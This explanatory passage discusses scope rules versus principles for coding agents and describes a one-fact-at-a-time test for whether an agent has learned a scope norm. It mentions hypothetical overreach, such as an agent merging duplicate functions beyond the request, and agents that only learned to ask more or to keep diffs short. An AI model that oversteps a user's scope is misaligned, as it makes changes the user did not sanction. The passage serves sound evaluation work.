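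A rule about scope, such as "edit only the files the user names", is easy to check, but following it would let the nightly job crash. A principle such as "make the changes the user would endorse" covers the nightly job, but a model could also use it to justify merging the formatting functions. A firm rule makes most sense when a mistake would be hard to undo, as when converting the dates in a production database without a backup. Judgement is safer for a related clean-up in a separate branch, because the user can still reject the result.

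Companies' advice on prompts can be more concrete. For example, Moonshot recommends setting explicit limits for Kimi K3. This helps users who know what to forbid, but they still have to anticipate the agent's mistakes.

Developers can test whether a model has learned a norm by changing one relevant fact at a time. In one version of the export task, every other file uses the same date format. In another, the formats conflict. A third adds a team policy of merging duplicate functions. The request stays the same, and the prompt doesn't spell out the scope, because spelling it out could hide the overreach the test is meant to find. A good agent would use the existing format in the first version, ask or state its assumption in the second, and merge the functions only in the third. An agent that has only learned to ask more often, or to keep its diffs short, would fail at least one version.
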